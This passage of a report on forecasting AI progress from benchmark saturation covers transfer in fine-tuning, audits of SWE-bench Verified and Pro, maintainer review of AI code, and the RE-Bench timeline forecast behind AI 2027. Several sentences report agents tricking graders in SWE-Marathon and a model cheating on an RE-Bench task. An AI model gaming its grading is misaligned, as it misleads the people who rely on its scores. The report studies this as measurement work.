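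Practice in one field seems to help a model more in other fields that are already familiar to it. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models on 3,000 examples from one field at a time, across six fields. Models improved at mathematics, coding and science, which are common in ordinary training text, even when they practiced in another field. They improved at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables mainly when they practiced in that same field. Practice in other fields also helped less on hard tasks than on easy ones.

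One of the researchers' larger models, trained on all six fields, scored 45% on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out, for example, who lives in which house from a list of clues. A model trained from the same base but mostly on mathematics scored 0.5% on the puzzles, even though it did better on a mathematics competition (47.5% against 34.9%). Anyone who inferred general reasoning ability from the competition scores would have been badly wrong about the puzzles.

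*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Models scored about 97% on a logic test after training on logic, but only about 30% after training on other fields. If guessing earns nothing, that difference equals 20 points of ability on the example curve, or 17 months of progress. Practice added only 2 to 4 points on MMLU and GSM8K. The researchers suspect that the base model had seen little logic before, which would explain why practice helped so much more on the logic test.

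Other experiments found more transfer. In *Reasoning Gym* (2025), training a small model on games improved its algebra by 21.8%, although it remained poor at the games. Training on logic improved its results on pattern-recognition tasks by 13.3%. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on puzzles helps with mathematics but not with coding. According to a survey, *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), training on mathematics alone raised logic puzzle results by 13.35% and lowered coding results by 3.23%.

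Part of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks. A gain on easy algebra may only mean that the model has learned to finish its reasoning and give an answer in the right form. The models are small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and most were trained on one field at a time. The big developers train on many kinds of task at once, and Cheng and colleagues found that training on a mixture of all six fields worked about as well as training on the target field alone, and sometimes better. Broad training may therefore carry over to new tasks better than these experiments suggest, but nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier model.

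### What practice costs

Fine-tuning takes little computation compared with the original training. In the first version of their study, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) noted that all their models had trained on at least 300 billion tokens of text. The multiple-choice questions came to about 30 million tokens, so training on them three times added at most 0.03% to that total.

Reinforcement learning costs more, because the model has to attempt every problem many times. Cheng and colleagues' models made 16 attempts at each problem. Each of their two full training runs used 160 processors for about three days, or about 11,500 processor-hours, which would cost about $35,000 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. Those runs covered six fields and up to 92,000 examples, so practice on a single task should cost much less. The big developers don't publish comparable figures.

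Good examples are often harder to get than computation. Cheng and colleagues started with 685,000 problems and kept 13% after removing duplicates, problems that were too easy, and problems whose answers looked wrong. They kept fewer than 2% of the science problems.

At 400 reports a week, the housing association collects 3,000 in about two months. If only 13% were usable, collecting 3,000 usable ones would take just over a year. The records also show whom the staff sent, who wasn't always the right person. Whether the first visit fixed the fault is a better check, but it works only if someone recorded the result.

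### Four combinations of practice

A simple forecast takes the date a benchmark was saturated and adds time for the extra difficulty of the target. It leaves out the effect of practice, so it can be too early or too late, depending on which of the two tasks developers have trained models for. In the table, the target is 10 points harder than the benchmark and ability grows by 14 points a year, so the forecast delay is always 9 months. The last two columns give the actual delay if practice is worth 4 points, roughly as on GSM8K, or 20 points, as on the logic test.

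| Trained for the benchmark? | Trained for the target? | Error of the simple forecast | Delay, 4 points | Delay, 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None if practice helped both equally | 9 months | 9 months |
| Yes | No | Too early | 12 months | 26 months |
| No | Yes | Too late | 5 months | 9 months before the benchmark |
| No | No | None from practice | 9 months | 9 months |

When developers have trained models for both tasks, the forecast is too early if practice helped more with the benchmark and too late if it helped more with the target. Developers usually give models more practice on a famous benchmark than on a private job. If practice added 20 points on the benchmark and 4 on the target, the delay is 22 months.

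Training for the benchmark alone is probably the most common case. In that case the forecast is too early, by 3 months in one example and 17 months in the other.

If models saturate a benchmark without training for it and someone then trains them for the target task, the forecast gives too late a date for mastering the target. If practice raised its score on the target by 20 points, a model could have mastered the target 9 months before the benchmark saturated. A low score on an untested kind of task is therefore weak evidence that models will stay bad at it, as the rapid rise in ARC-AGI scores also suggests.

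As long as nobody has trained models for either task, practice causes no error in the forecast. Once the target task becomes valuable enough for a developer to collect examples of it, the forecast date will be too late.

Contamination makes the forecast too early whether or not anyone has trained for the target, and the forecaster has no sensible way to choose how many points to correct it by. The forecaster should discard the contaminated benchmark's saturation date and use another benchmark.

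The repair reports currently belong in the second row, with a delay of 12 to 26 months if these figures are about right. Fine-tuning would move them to the first row. To have enough examples by then, the association would have to start recording now which visits fixed the fault.

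## SWE-bench: from passing tests to finished software

Software projects already keep the kind of record the housing association lacks. GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, holds years of reported faults, the changes that fixed them and the tests that check the fixes. *SWE-bench* (2023) turned this history into a benchmark of 2,294 problems from 12 public Python projects.

The model gets the original bug report and the project's code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code to fix the bug. It never sees the tests that decide whether it succeeded. Some of these tests failed before the fix and must now pass, while the rest already passed and must still pass, so a change that breaks something else doesn't count. In one problem from Django, a framework for building websites, the check on new usernames accepted a name that ended in a line break. The programmers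 fixed this by changing the end of a search pattern in two places.

### From 2% to 81%

In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. Some failures were due to flawed problems, whose tests rejected correct fixes or whose fault reports were too vague to act on. OpenAI had 93 programmers help to screen 1,699 of the problems, and in August 2024 it published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that passed. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that GPT-4o scored 33.2% on this set with the best public harness, twice the 16% it had scored on the original. Changing the questions raised the score by as much as a gain of about 4 points of ability would on the example curve, or nearly four months of progress at 14 points a year.

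By early 2025 the best models solved 40% to 52% of the Verified problems, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Progress then slowed, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a gain of only 6 percentage points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, over the six months to February 2026.

To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a fix that calls the function anything else fails. In another 18.8%,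 the tests checked for behaviour that the report didn't mention. The report for a problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the tests check for three because the programmer had fixed all three in a single change.

Models sometimes passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, over 15 turns each. Each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. For the username problem, Gemini needed only the identification number to do so.

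OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and advised other developers to do the same. It published no estimate of how many percentage points of the models' scores came from memorization, so a forecaster can't simply subtract them.

### A saturation date with an uncertain ceiling

Faults in 59.4% of 138 problems make 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the whole set. If models can't pass any of those and the other 418 are sound, the noise ceiling is 83.6%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, although Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The saturation date depends on which estimate is right:

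| Ceiling | Near-optimal from | Date reached | Expected score in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no faulty problems) | 90% | after February 2026 | 93% |
| 95% (5% faulty) | 85.5% | after February 2026 | 90% |
| 90% (10% faulty) | 81% | about February 2026 | 86% |
| 83.6% (OpenAI's audit) | 75.2% | about August 2025 | 82% |

The last column starts from the August 2025 score of 74.9% and adds six months of progress at 14 points a year on the example curve. The actual score was 80.9%, which fits the lowest ceiling best. A few very hard problems would slow the rise in the same way, so the match doesn't prove that this ceiling is correct.

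The ceiling in the table is also not a hard limit, because models pass some faulty problems from memory. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 problems (80%), including 31 faulty ones. It has then solved 369 of the 418 sound problems (88%), just short of near-optimal. Counting only the sound problems would therefore move the date from August towards the end of 2025.

A forecaster can avoid most of this uncertainty by using the date when models were halfway to the ceiling. Halfway is 50% if the ceiling is 100% and 41.8% if it is 83.6%, and the best models scored between 40% and 52% in early 2025. The halfway date is therefore known to within a few months, while the saturation date could be off by half a year or more.

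### A harder set, and a second audit

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark in September 2025, when the best models scored about 75% on the Verified set. It has 1,865 problems from 41 projects, including business applications, and some of the problems are private. Each problem may take a professional hours or days, and the fix often involves several files. People checked every problem and added context so that it could be solved from the description. Deng and Da report that widely used models, all run with the same harness, scored below 45%.

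Scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, runs the benchmark independently and reports reproducing OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4 in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

In February OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for the Verified set, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after an audit. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspect problems. AI agents then investigated each one by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken problems, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers also reviewed each suspect problem and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the set.

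Many faults were of the same kinds as before, but some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the main fault in 4.1% of the public problems according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers.

The best score is higher than the share of sound problems. A score of 80.3% means 587 solved problems, but by the lower count only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Tests that check too little can account for about 30 of those. For the other 26 or more, the model must have correctly guessed or remembered requirements that the description left out or got wrong. The share of sound problems is therefore not the highest possible score on this benchmark, and nobody has published a better estimate.

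### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Maintainers, the people who run a software project, look for more than passing tests before they accept a change. In an early comparison, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. For the 2026 study, METR hired four maintainers of three projects in the Verified set to review 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the set's problems. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers weren't told who had written each change.

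Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR divided the models' approval rates by this figure, so a model with 34% approval counts as 50%.

Even after this adjustment, approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They objected to poor style, to changes that broke other code, and to some that didn't fix the fault at all. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

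The length of this delay depends on how it is calculated. On the example curve, a drop from 70% to 46% equals 4.6 points of ability, or about four months. METR also calculated time horizons for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were about 50 minutes by the tests but only 8 by the maintainers' decisions. If horizons double every four months, that is a delay of nearly 11 months. METR warns that these horizons are unstable because the benchmark's problems don't vary much in length, so the four-month estimate deserves at least as much weight.

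The gap may also be widening. Approval rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference is no longer significant when the analysis includes only record-setting models. If the gap is constant, a forecaster can add a fixed delay to the benchmark's saturation date.

METR doesn't claim that the models were unable to satisfy the maintainers. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a programmer would read the reviewer's comments and try again. The study also included no models from after 2025.

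Although METR's findings seem to conflict with OpenAI's audit, both can be right if the tests are too strict on a minority of problems and too lenient on many others. OpenAI found many tests that reject correct fixes, but it had deliberately looked at problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests would be concentrated. When METR's maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. METR's sample was small and not random, and it came from only three projects.

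### From accepted code to released software

In early 2025, when models could solve about half of the Verified set, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers slower. Later studies of ordinary programming work find gains. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before merging it.

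The average number of pull requests per active developer per month rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. To find out how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, relative to colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that the tools increased output by a factor of 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start, and one of the stricter methods found no significant effect. The pull requests also got larger, which is evidence that developers weren't merely splitting their work into smaller pieces.

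Reviewers couldn't keep up with the company's pull requests, which tripled in number while the number of people reviewing them rose by half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, so He and colleagues see no sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out defects that take longer to appear.

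More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. With all types of tool combined, the number of commits (saved units of code changes) rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases (numbered versions that users can install) by 30%. The 180% includes agents that work unattended, but the 30% doesn't, because those agents can't publish releases themselves. The table separates two other types, tools that complete code as the developer types and agents that work under a developer's supervision.

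| Output | Code completion | Supervised agents | Limit if only code-writing improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | none |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +59% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +20% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +9% |

The last column follows from Demirer and colleagues' model of software production, in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They fitted the model to the results for code completion. If one stage produces A times as much as before and people put the same effort into the next, the next stage's output grows by the factor

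growth of next stage = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

When A is very large, the first term approaches zero and the factor is 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. Applying the formula to each later stage gives the rest of the column. By this calculation, unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9%, and code completion had already raised them that much. Supervised agents raised them by more, presumably because they also help people prepare commits and pull requests. The model is a simplification because developers who spend less time writing code can spend more on the later stages.

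App store data show the same loss at a later stage. Monthly releases of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people don't discover them. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

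The two studies differ on why the gains grew over time. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, Demirer and colleagues found that the effect was stable for months and then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. They attribute the rise to the better model. In the other study, He and colleagues found that gains grew with a developer's accumulated use, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of model releases. An invented release date had as large an effect in their tests as the real ones. A forecaster should expect output to follow ability within weeks if better models are the main cause, but allow several more months if developers have to learn how to use the tools. The company in He and colleagues' study took ten months to reach its goal.

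### Delays to ability and delays to its effects

Whether these shortfalls should change a forecast depends on what it predicts. A model may be able to write a change that maintainers accept long before companies release twice as much software.

Untested requirements delay the first event. A model whose fix breaks another part of the program can't yet do the job, however high its test score. Poor style is a less serious obstacle. If a page of the project's rules and one round of comments are enough to correct it, the model already had the ability and lacked only instructions. The delay of four to eleven months is therefore probably too long for a model that can revise its work.

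Benchmarks also supply context that a programmer would have to find. Every SWE-bench problem begins with a written report of a fault that somebody thought worth fixing and then fixed, and for SWE-bench Pro, Deng and Da added information where it was missing. In ordinary work, the report may be wrong, or the customer may want something else. A high score on SWE-bench Pro is little evidence that a model can recognise this and ask the right question. And if only a colleague remembers the reason for an odd piece of code, even a perfect model has to wait for the colleague to explain it. At He and colleagues' company, AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Missing explanations could be one reason, though the older projects also use older technology. None of these studies measures how long a lack of context delays a model.

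Human review mostly delays the effects of better models. Better models make fewer mistakes and need less checking, but a company needs evidence of that before it can safely check less. The company described by He and colleagues reduced human review within months, so the delay can be short if managers accept the risk.

Other limits would remain even if the model never made a mistake. Somebody has to decide which product to build, customers have to agree to change systems, and people have limited time to use apps. If the housing association had six plumbers, a model that sorted every repair report perfectly could send them to the right addresses, but they could still only do so many repairs a day. A forecast of what models can do should ignore these limits, though they may be the main influence on how many leaks get repaired.

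### What the date did predict

Saturation of the Verified set may still have been good evidence about coding skill. In September 2025, models scored 23.3% on the longer problems in SWE-bench Pro, which could have suggested that on Verified they had memorised short fixes from a dozen well-known projects. Eight months later, models solved 80.3% of the longer problems. Memorisation explains less of that result than of the Verified scores, because OpenAI found much rarer and milder signs of it on SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete original fix.

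A simple forecast from the older benchmark would even have underestimated progress. Of the 500 Verified problems, 196 take a person less than 15 minutes and only 45 take more than an hour, so half an hour is a fair guess for a typical one. If a typical SWE-bench Pro problem takes four hours, it is three doublings longer. With horizons doubling every four months, models should have needed a year to match their Verified scores on it. The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% was also slightly faster than general progress would suggest. On the example curve, that rise takes about 12 points of ability, or ten months at 14 points a year.

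Lenient tests inflated the final score somewhat, and developers had a strong incentive to train their models for a benchmark that OpenAI had recommended. That incentive limits what a forecaster can conclude from the saturation date. The date was a good guide to progress on a harder task of the same kind that developers wanted their models to master, but many jobs don't fit that description.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026) offers a further test, with 20 software tasks so long that an attempt uses 27.2 million tokens on average. In June 2026 the best agents solved fewer than 30% of them. In 13.8% of attempts, agents tried to trick the grading software or otherwise avoid the intended work, so a high score will need checking. Going from 30% to 90% takes 14 points on the example curve, which implies that agents will solve 18 of the 20 tasks by about June 2027. If they take much longer, the quick step from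 the Verified set to SWE-bench Pro will have been a poor guide to progress on very long projects.

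## RE-Bench: a forecast built from saturation and remaining gaps

The delay formula combines all the differences between a benchmark and a target task into a single number, measured in points. A forecaster can instead list the differences and estimate how many months each will take to overcome. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) does this for the work of programmers at a leading AI company. Its "benchmarks and gaps" method starts from the date when models saturate RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR.

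The forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, but it didn't set the scenario's dates. Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's timeline was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the team began writing.

### The starting point

RE-Bench has seven tasks of the kind that engineers at AI companies do, such as writing a script to train a model or making code run faster. None has a single right answer, so the score measures how good the result is. A score of 1 means the result is as good as a reference solution. Human experts had a median score of 0.12 after two hours of work and 0.66 after eight. In spring 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6.

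It did so with best-of-K, making several attempts and keeping the highest-scoring one. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed this because the human experts could also check their scores as they worked, but required the model to cost no more than a person. They dropped two of the seven tasks, one because models could succeed at it by luck, which best-of-K rewards, and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it and METR had not found a prompt that stopped it.

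The forecasters defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, which beats about 95% of the human attempts. They judged this to be about the level of the best human expert. Estimates of the highest achievable score average 1.67 over the seven tasks, but the forecasters chose a lower figure to make sure a model could reach it.

The forecast estimated the date of saturation by fitting an S-curve to the record scores over time. The scores were still far from the top, so the forecast had to assume a ceiling, which it set at 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The curve reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. With a ceiling of 1.67 and the same steepness, the curve would have taken about 40% longer to rise from 0.6 to 1.5, because it flattens as it nears its ceiling.

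The forecasters then adjusted the date by judgement. Lifland's 80% interval for saturation ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

### Seven gaps

The target was a "superhuman coder". A company with 1,000 research engineers, for example, has one if it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30,000 copies of an AI system, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The tasks include carrying out experiments but not deciding which experiments are worth doing.

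Lifland and Jurkovic identified seven gaps between saturating RE-Bench and reaching this target. The table gives each forecaster's median and 80% interval, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The last column combines the estimates of professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

| Gap | What the system must newly manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take people about a month | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
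| Engineering complexity | Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | The company's own projects | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
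| Cost and speed | The same work, 30 times faster and with 30 times as many workers | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

For the first gap, Lifland guessed that a model that had just saturated RE-Bench would have an 80% time horizon of about 2.5 hours. The midpoint of his range for the required horizon is about 90 hours, which is roughly five doublings from 2.5. At three months each, those doublings would take 15 months, close to the 18 months in his simulation.

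The other gaps have much less data behind them. For engineering complexity, Lifland estimated that handling larger codebases would take two more doublings, or six months. He halved this to three months because the tasks would not be getting harder in any other way at the same time, then divided and multiplied that figure by six to get the interval.

### From gaps to a date

Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so a system has to pass them in order, and the simulation adds up the gaps. It draws the length of each gap at random from its interval, with a correlation of 0.7 between the gaps, because if one is hard to cross, the others probably are too.

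The sum is in months at the 2024 pace, and the forecasters expected AI to speed up its own development along the way. Lifland and Jurkovic intended the speed of algorithmic progress, relative to progress without AI's help, to follow this formula:

speed = 1 + (start − 1) × ((end − 1) / (start − 1))^(share of the gaps crossed)

In the example, the speed of algorithmic progress starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder. At the halfway point it is 1.87. Better algorithms account for half of AI progress in the model. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which AI doesn't speed up, so overall progress at the halfway point is 1.43 times as fast.

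The original code left out the subtraction and addition of 1. At the halfway point, it put algorithmic progress at 3.06 times normal speed and overall progress at about twice normal speed. The intended formula converts Lifland's 42.5 months to 28 calendar months, while the faulty code gives 22.

The simulation also makes two smaller adjustments. It halves the growth of computing power from 2029, because companies will struggle to keep raising their spending, and it subtracts about a month, because companies have their best models before the public does.

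The critic titotal, in a post discussed below, put Lifland's median time to saturation at about 1.8 years, which would mean saturation in early 2027. Adding the 22 months gives late 2028, which matches Lifland's published median of December 2028. His 80% interval ran from December 2025 to after 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. After adjustment for factors outside the model, such as geopolitics and the economy, Lifland's median became 2030, Jurkovic's 2028 and FutureSearch's 2033.

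### Three gaps in sequence or in parallel

A smaller version shows how much the order of the gaps and the correlation matter. It uses three of Lifland's gaps: engineering complexity (median 3 months), feedback loops (6), and cost and speed (6.9). Each follows a lognormal distribution with his 80% interval. The total is the sum of the three if developers have to cross them in sequence, or the longest of the three if they can work on all of them from the start. The table gives the approximate median and 80% interval in months at the 2024 pace.

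| | Independent | Correlation of 0.7 | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 27 (8–105) | 19 (3–110) | 16 (2–110) |
| In parallel | 18 (4–85) | 11 (2–70) | 7 (1–48) |

The three medians add up to 15.9 months, but the median total is 27 months if the gaps are independent. Each gap has a small chance of being very long, and with three gaps there is a fair chance that at least one is. If the gaps were perfectly correlated, all three would be at their medians together, and the median total would be 15.9 months.

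Correlation between the times needed to cross the gaps hardly changes the slow end of the forecast, but it makes a fast outcome much more likely. The chance of crossing all three gaps within six months is about 6% if the times are independent and 20% if their correlation is 0.7. The authors had no data for estimating the correlation, and their choice of 0.7 raised the probability of a superhuman coder arriving soon.

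If developers close the gaps in parallel, the median shortens by a third or more, and they do work on cost, large codebases and vague instructions at the same time. Lifland allowed for some of this when he estimated the gaps. For example, he assumed that a system able to handle huge projects would already be 50% to 90% of the way to working without feedback. His estimates in months are meant to cover only what is left, which is harder to estimate than the whole gap.

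### Where the numbers came from

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected to nearly every step. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, found that the simulation never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench. It used the forecasters' own intervals for the saturation date, which differed a lot from the curve's. Lifland replied in the comments that he favours adjusting a model's results by intuition, but agreed that the write-up should have made this clearer.

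The curve itself was also weak evidence. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, it came out barely above the existing record. Lifland answered that a ceiling of 0.5 makes no sense when reference solutions score 1. He is right, but the scores available in 2025 were not enough to determine whether the ceiling was 1.67 or 2.0. With a ceiling of 1.4, models would never have reached the saturation level.

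A more damaging objection is that the forecast's rate of progress jumps where RE-Bench meets the first gap. In Lifland's median case, the 80% time horizon grows from 15 minutes in early 2025 to 2.5 hours at saturation 1.8 years later, doubling every six and a half months. It then doubles every three months. Lifland's estimate for early 2025 was a doubling every four and a half months, and nothing about saturating a benchmark explains why progress would be slower than that beforehand and faster afterwards. In titotal's view, the model should have started from current time horizons and left RE-Bench out.

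Lifland conceded that this was plausible. RE-Bench was in the model partly because an early version of the model predated METR's work on time horizons. Once forecasters had a direct measure of progress on longer tasks, the saturation date added little except another uncertain estimate.

titotal had less to say about the lengths of the remaining gaps, but pointed out that they describe a technology that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check them. The published reasoning bears this out. For feedback loops, Lifland multiplied three ranges: 1 to 18 months for the loss of best-of-K, a factor of 2 to 10 for tasks that are harder still to check, and a factor of 10% to 50% for what earlier progress would leave undone. He asked OpenAI's model o3-mini for the product and accepted its answer of roughly 0.8 to 45 months. If the three ranges are independent and lognormal, the product is actually 0.7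 to 27 months, with a median of 4.2 months instead of 6.

Jurkovic used more data on the same gap, but his median estimate was 3 months, shorter than the data suggested. On METR's tasks, models did as well on messy work as they had on tidy work 7 to 15 months earlier. From the effect of best-of-K, he calculated a gap of 12 to 24 months and expected half of it to be closed already, which leaves 6 to 12 months. He chose a lower median partly because he thought training on easily checked tasks might carry over to others. He may be right, but his estimate depends more on that opinion than on the measurements.

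The housing association could check its estimates by testing a model on both vague and clear repair reports. Lifland and Jurkovic couldn't run an equivalent test, because no model in 2025 could complete a month-long software project even with clear instructions.

Forecasters who agree about benchmark progress can also disagree about the remaining gaps. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Lifland and the company Mechanize, who disagree on how well benchmarks represent progress towards AI that can do most human work. Someone who expects benchmarks to saturate early may still expect such AI to arrive late if they think benchmarks leave out enough of that work.

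### Corrections and a new model

Without the assumption that AI speeds up its own development, titotal found, Lifland's median would have been four years later. The formula also implied, implausibly, that AI research in 2022 was much slower than the forecasters themselves believed.

In its December 2025 *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project traced this mostly to the missing 1 in the code. Correcting it made the median about nine months later. The group rejected most of the other criticisms. It argued that people have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is a better guide than intuition alone.

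That is a reasonable defence of publishing a model, but it doesn't show that the model's dates deserve much weight. In May 2025, Lifland had already moved his median for benchmarks and gaps from December 2028 to March 2030. More than half of the change came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. He later found a mistake in his estimate for cost and speed, which should have been 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data used, instead of 0.6.

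On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a replacement, the AI Futures Model. It keeps the assumption that AI speeds up its own development but no longer starts from RE-Bench. It relies heavily on time horizons, with each doubling taking about 8% less progress than the one before.

The forecasters' personal medians also moved. TheZvi noted in 2025, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, that Kokotajlo's had moved from 2027 to 2028. By February 2026, Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in 2029, and Lifland expected it in the early 2030s.

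### RE-Bench scores since the forecast

Models have become much better at RE-Bench. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's public run logs, gives pass rates of 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. Pass rates can't distinguish between models that pass almost every time, so in that sense the benchmark was saturated about when the curve predicted.

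However, a model passes a task by matching the human experts' average score after eight hours, which is far below the forecast's level of 1.5. A model could pass every task with an average score of 0.8, so the pass rates don't show whether or when models reached 1.5. The forecast's first milestone therefore still has no firm date.

Cheating makes the date less certain, because the pass rates cover all seven tasks, including the two that Lifland and Jurkovic dropped. If the tasks are weighted equally and we disregard every pass on those two, Opus 4.6 must still have passed at least 96% of its attempts at the other five, while Opus 4.5 could have passed anywhere from 47% to 87%. The two models came out less than three months apart, so the two doubtful tasks can't shift the date when passing became nearly certain by more than that.

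Cheating on the other five tasks could matter more. RE-Bench lets a model check its score any number of times, which helps it find weaknesses in the scoring as well as better solutions. Agents may try to trick the grader, as some did in SWE-Marathon. Continuous scores are especially vulnerable because one exploit that earns an impossibly high score can lift the average over five tasks past 1.5. Someone would have to read the transcripts and remove such attempts to date saturation properly.

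### Grading the scenario

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with what happened in its first year. The group estimated that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of those concern computing power, which the group considers less informative about AI's abilities.

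How closely events matched the predictions differed greatly between categories. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. In a later reply on the blog Second Thoughts, someone who appears to have co-written the scenario said that revenue had since moved further ahead of the prediction.

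In the scenario, models improved from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. If OpenAI's audit is right, the benchmark's noise ceiling is about 83.6%, which is below the predicted score, so part of the shortfall is weak evidence about the pace of progress.

Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation run in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. They grew at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the group publicised, which contained an error. The close match with the simulation supports the time horizon forecast but doesn't test the other six gaps, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and small codebases.

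AI's contribution to AI research was further behind. The AI Futures Project says this was mostly because it overestimated the contribution in early 2025, before METR's trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By the end of 2025, the estimated contribution had only reached the level the scenario assumed at its start. This is probably the most important miss, because the speed-up in AI research shortened Lifland's original forecast by four years.

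The scenario placed the rise from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. If progress continues at 65% of the predicted pace, that rise would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expects slower growth in computing power and research staff, so it puts the rise between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

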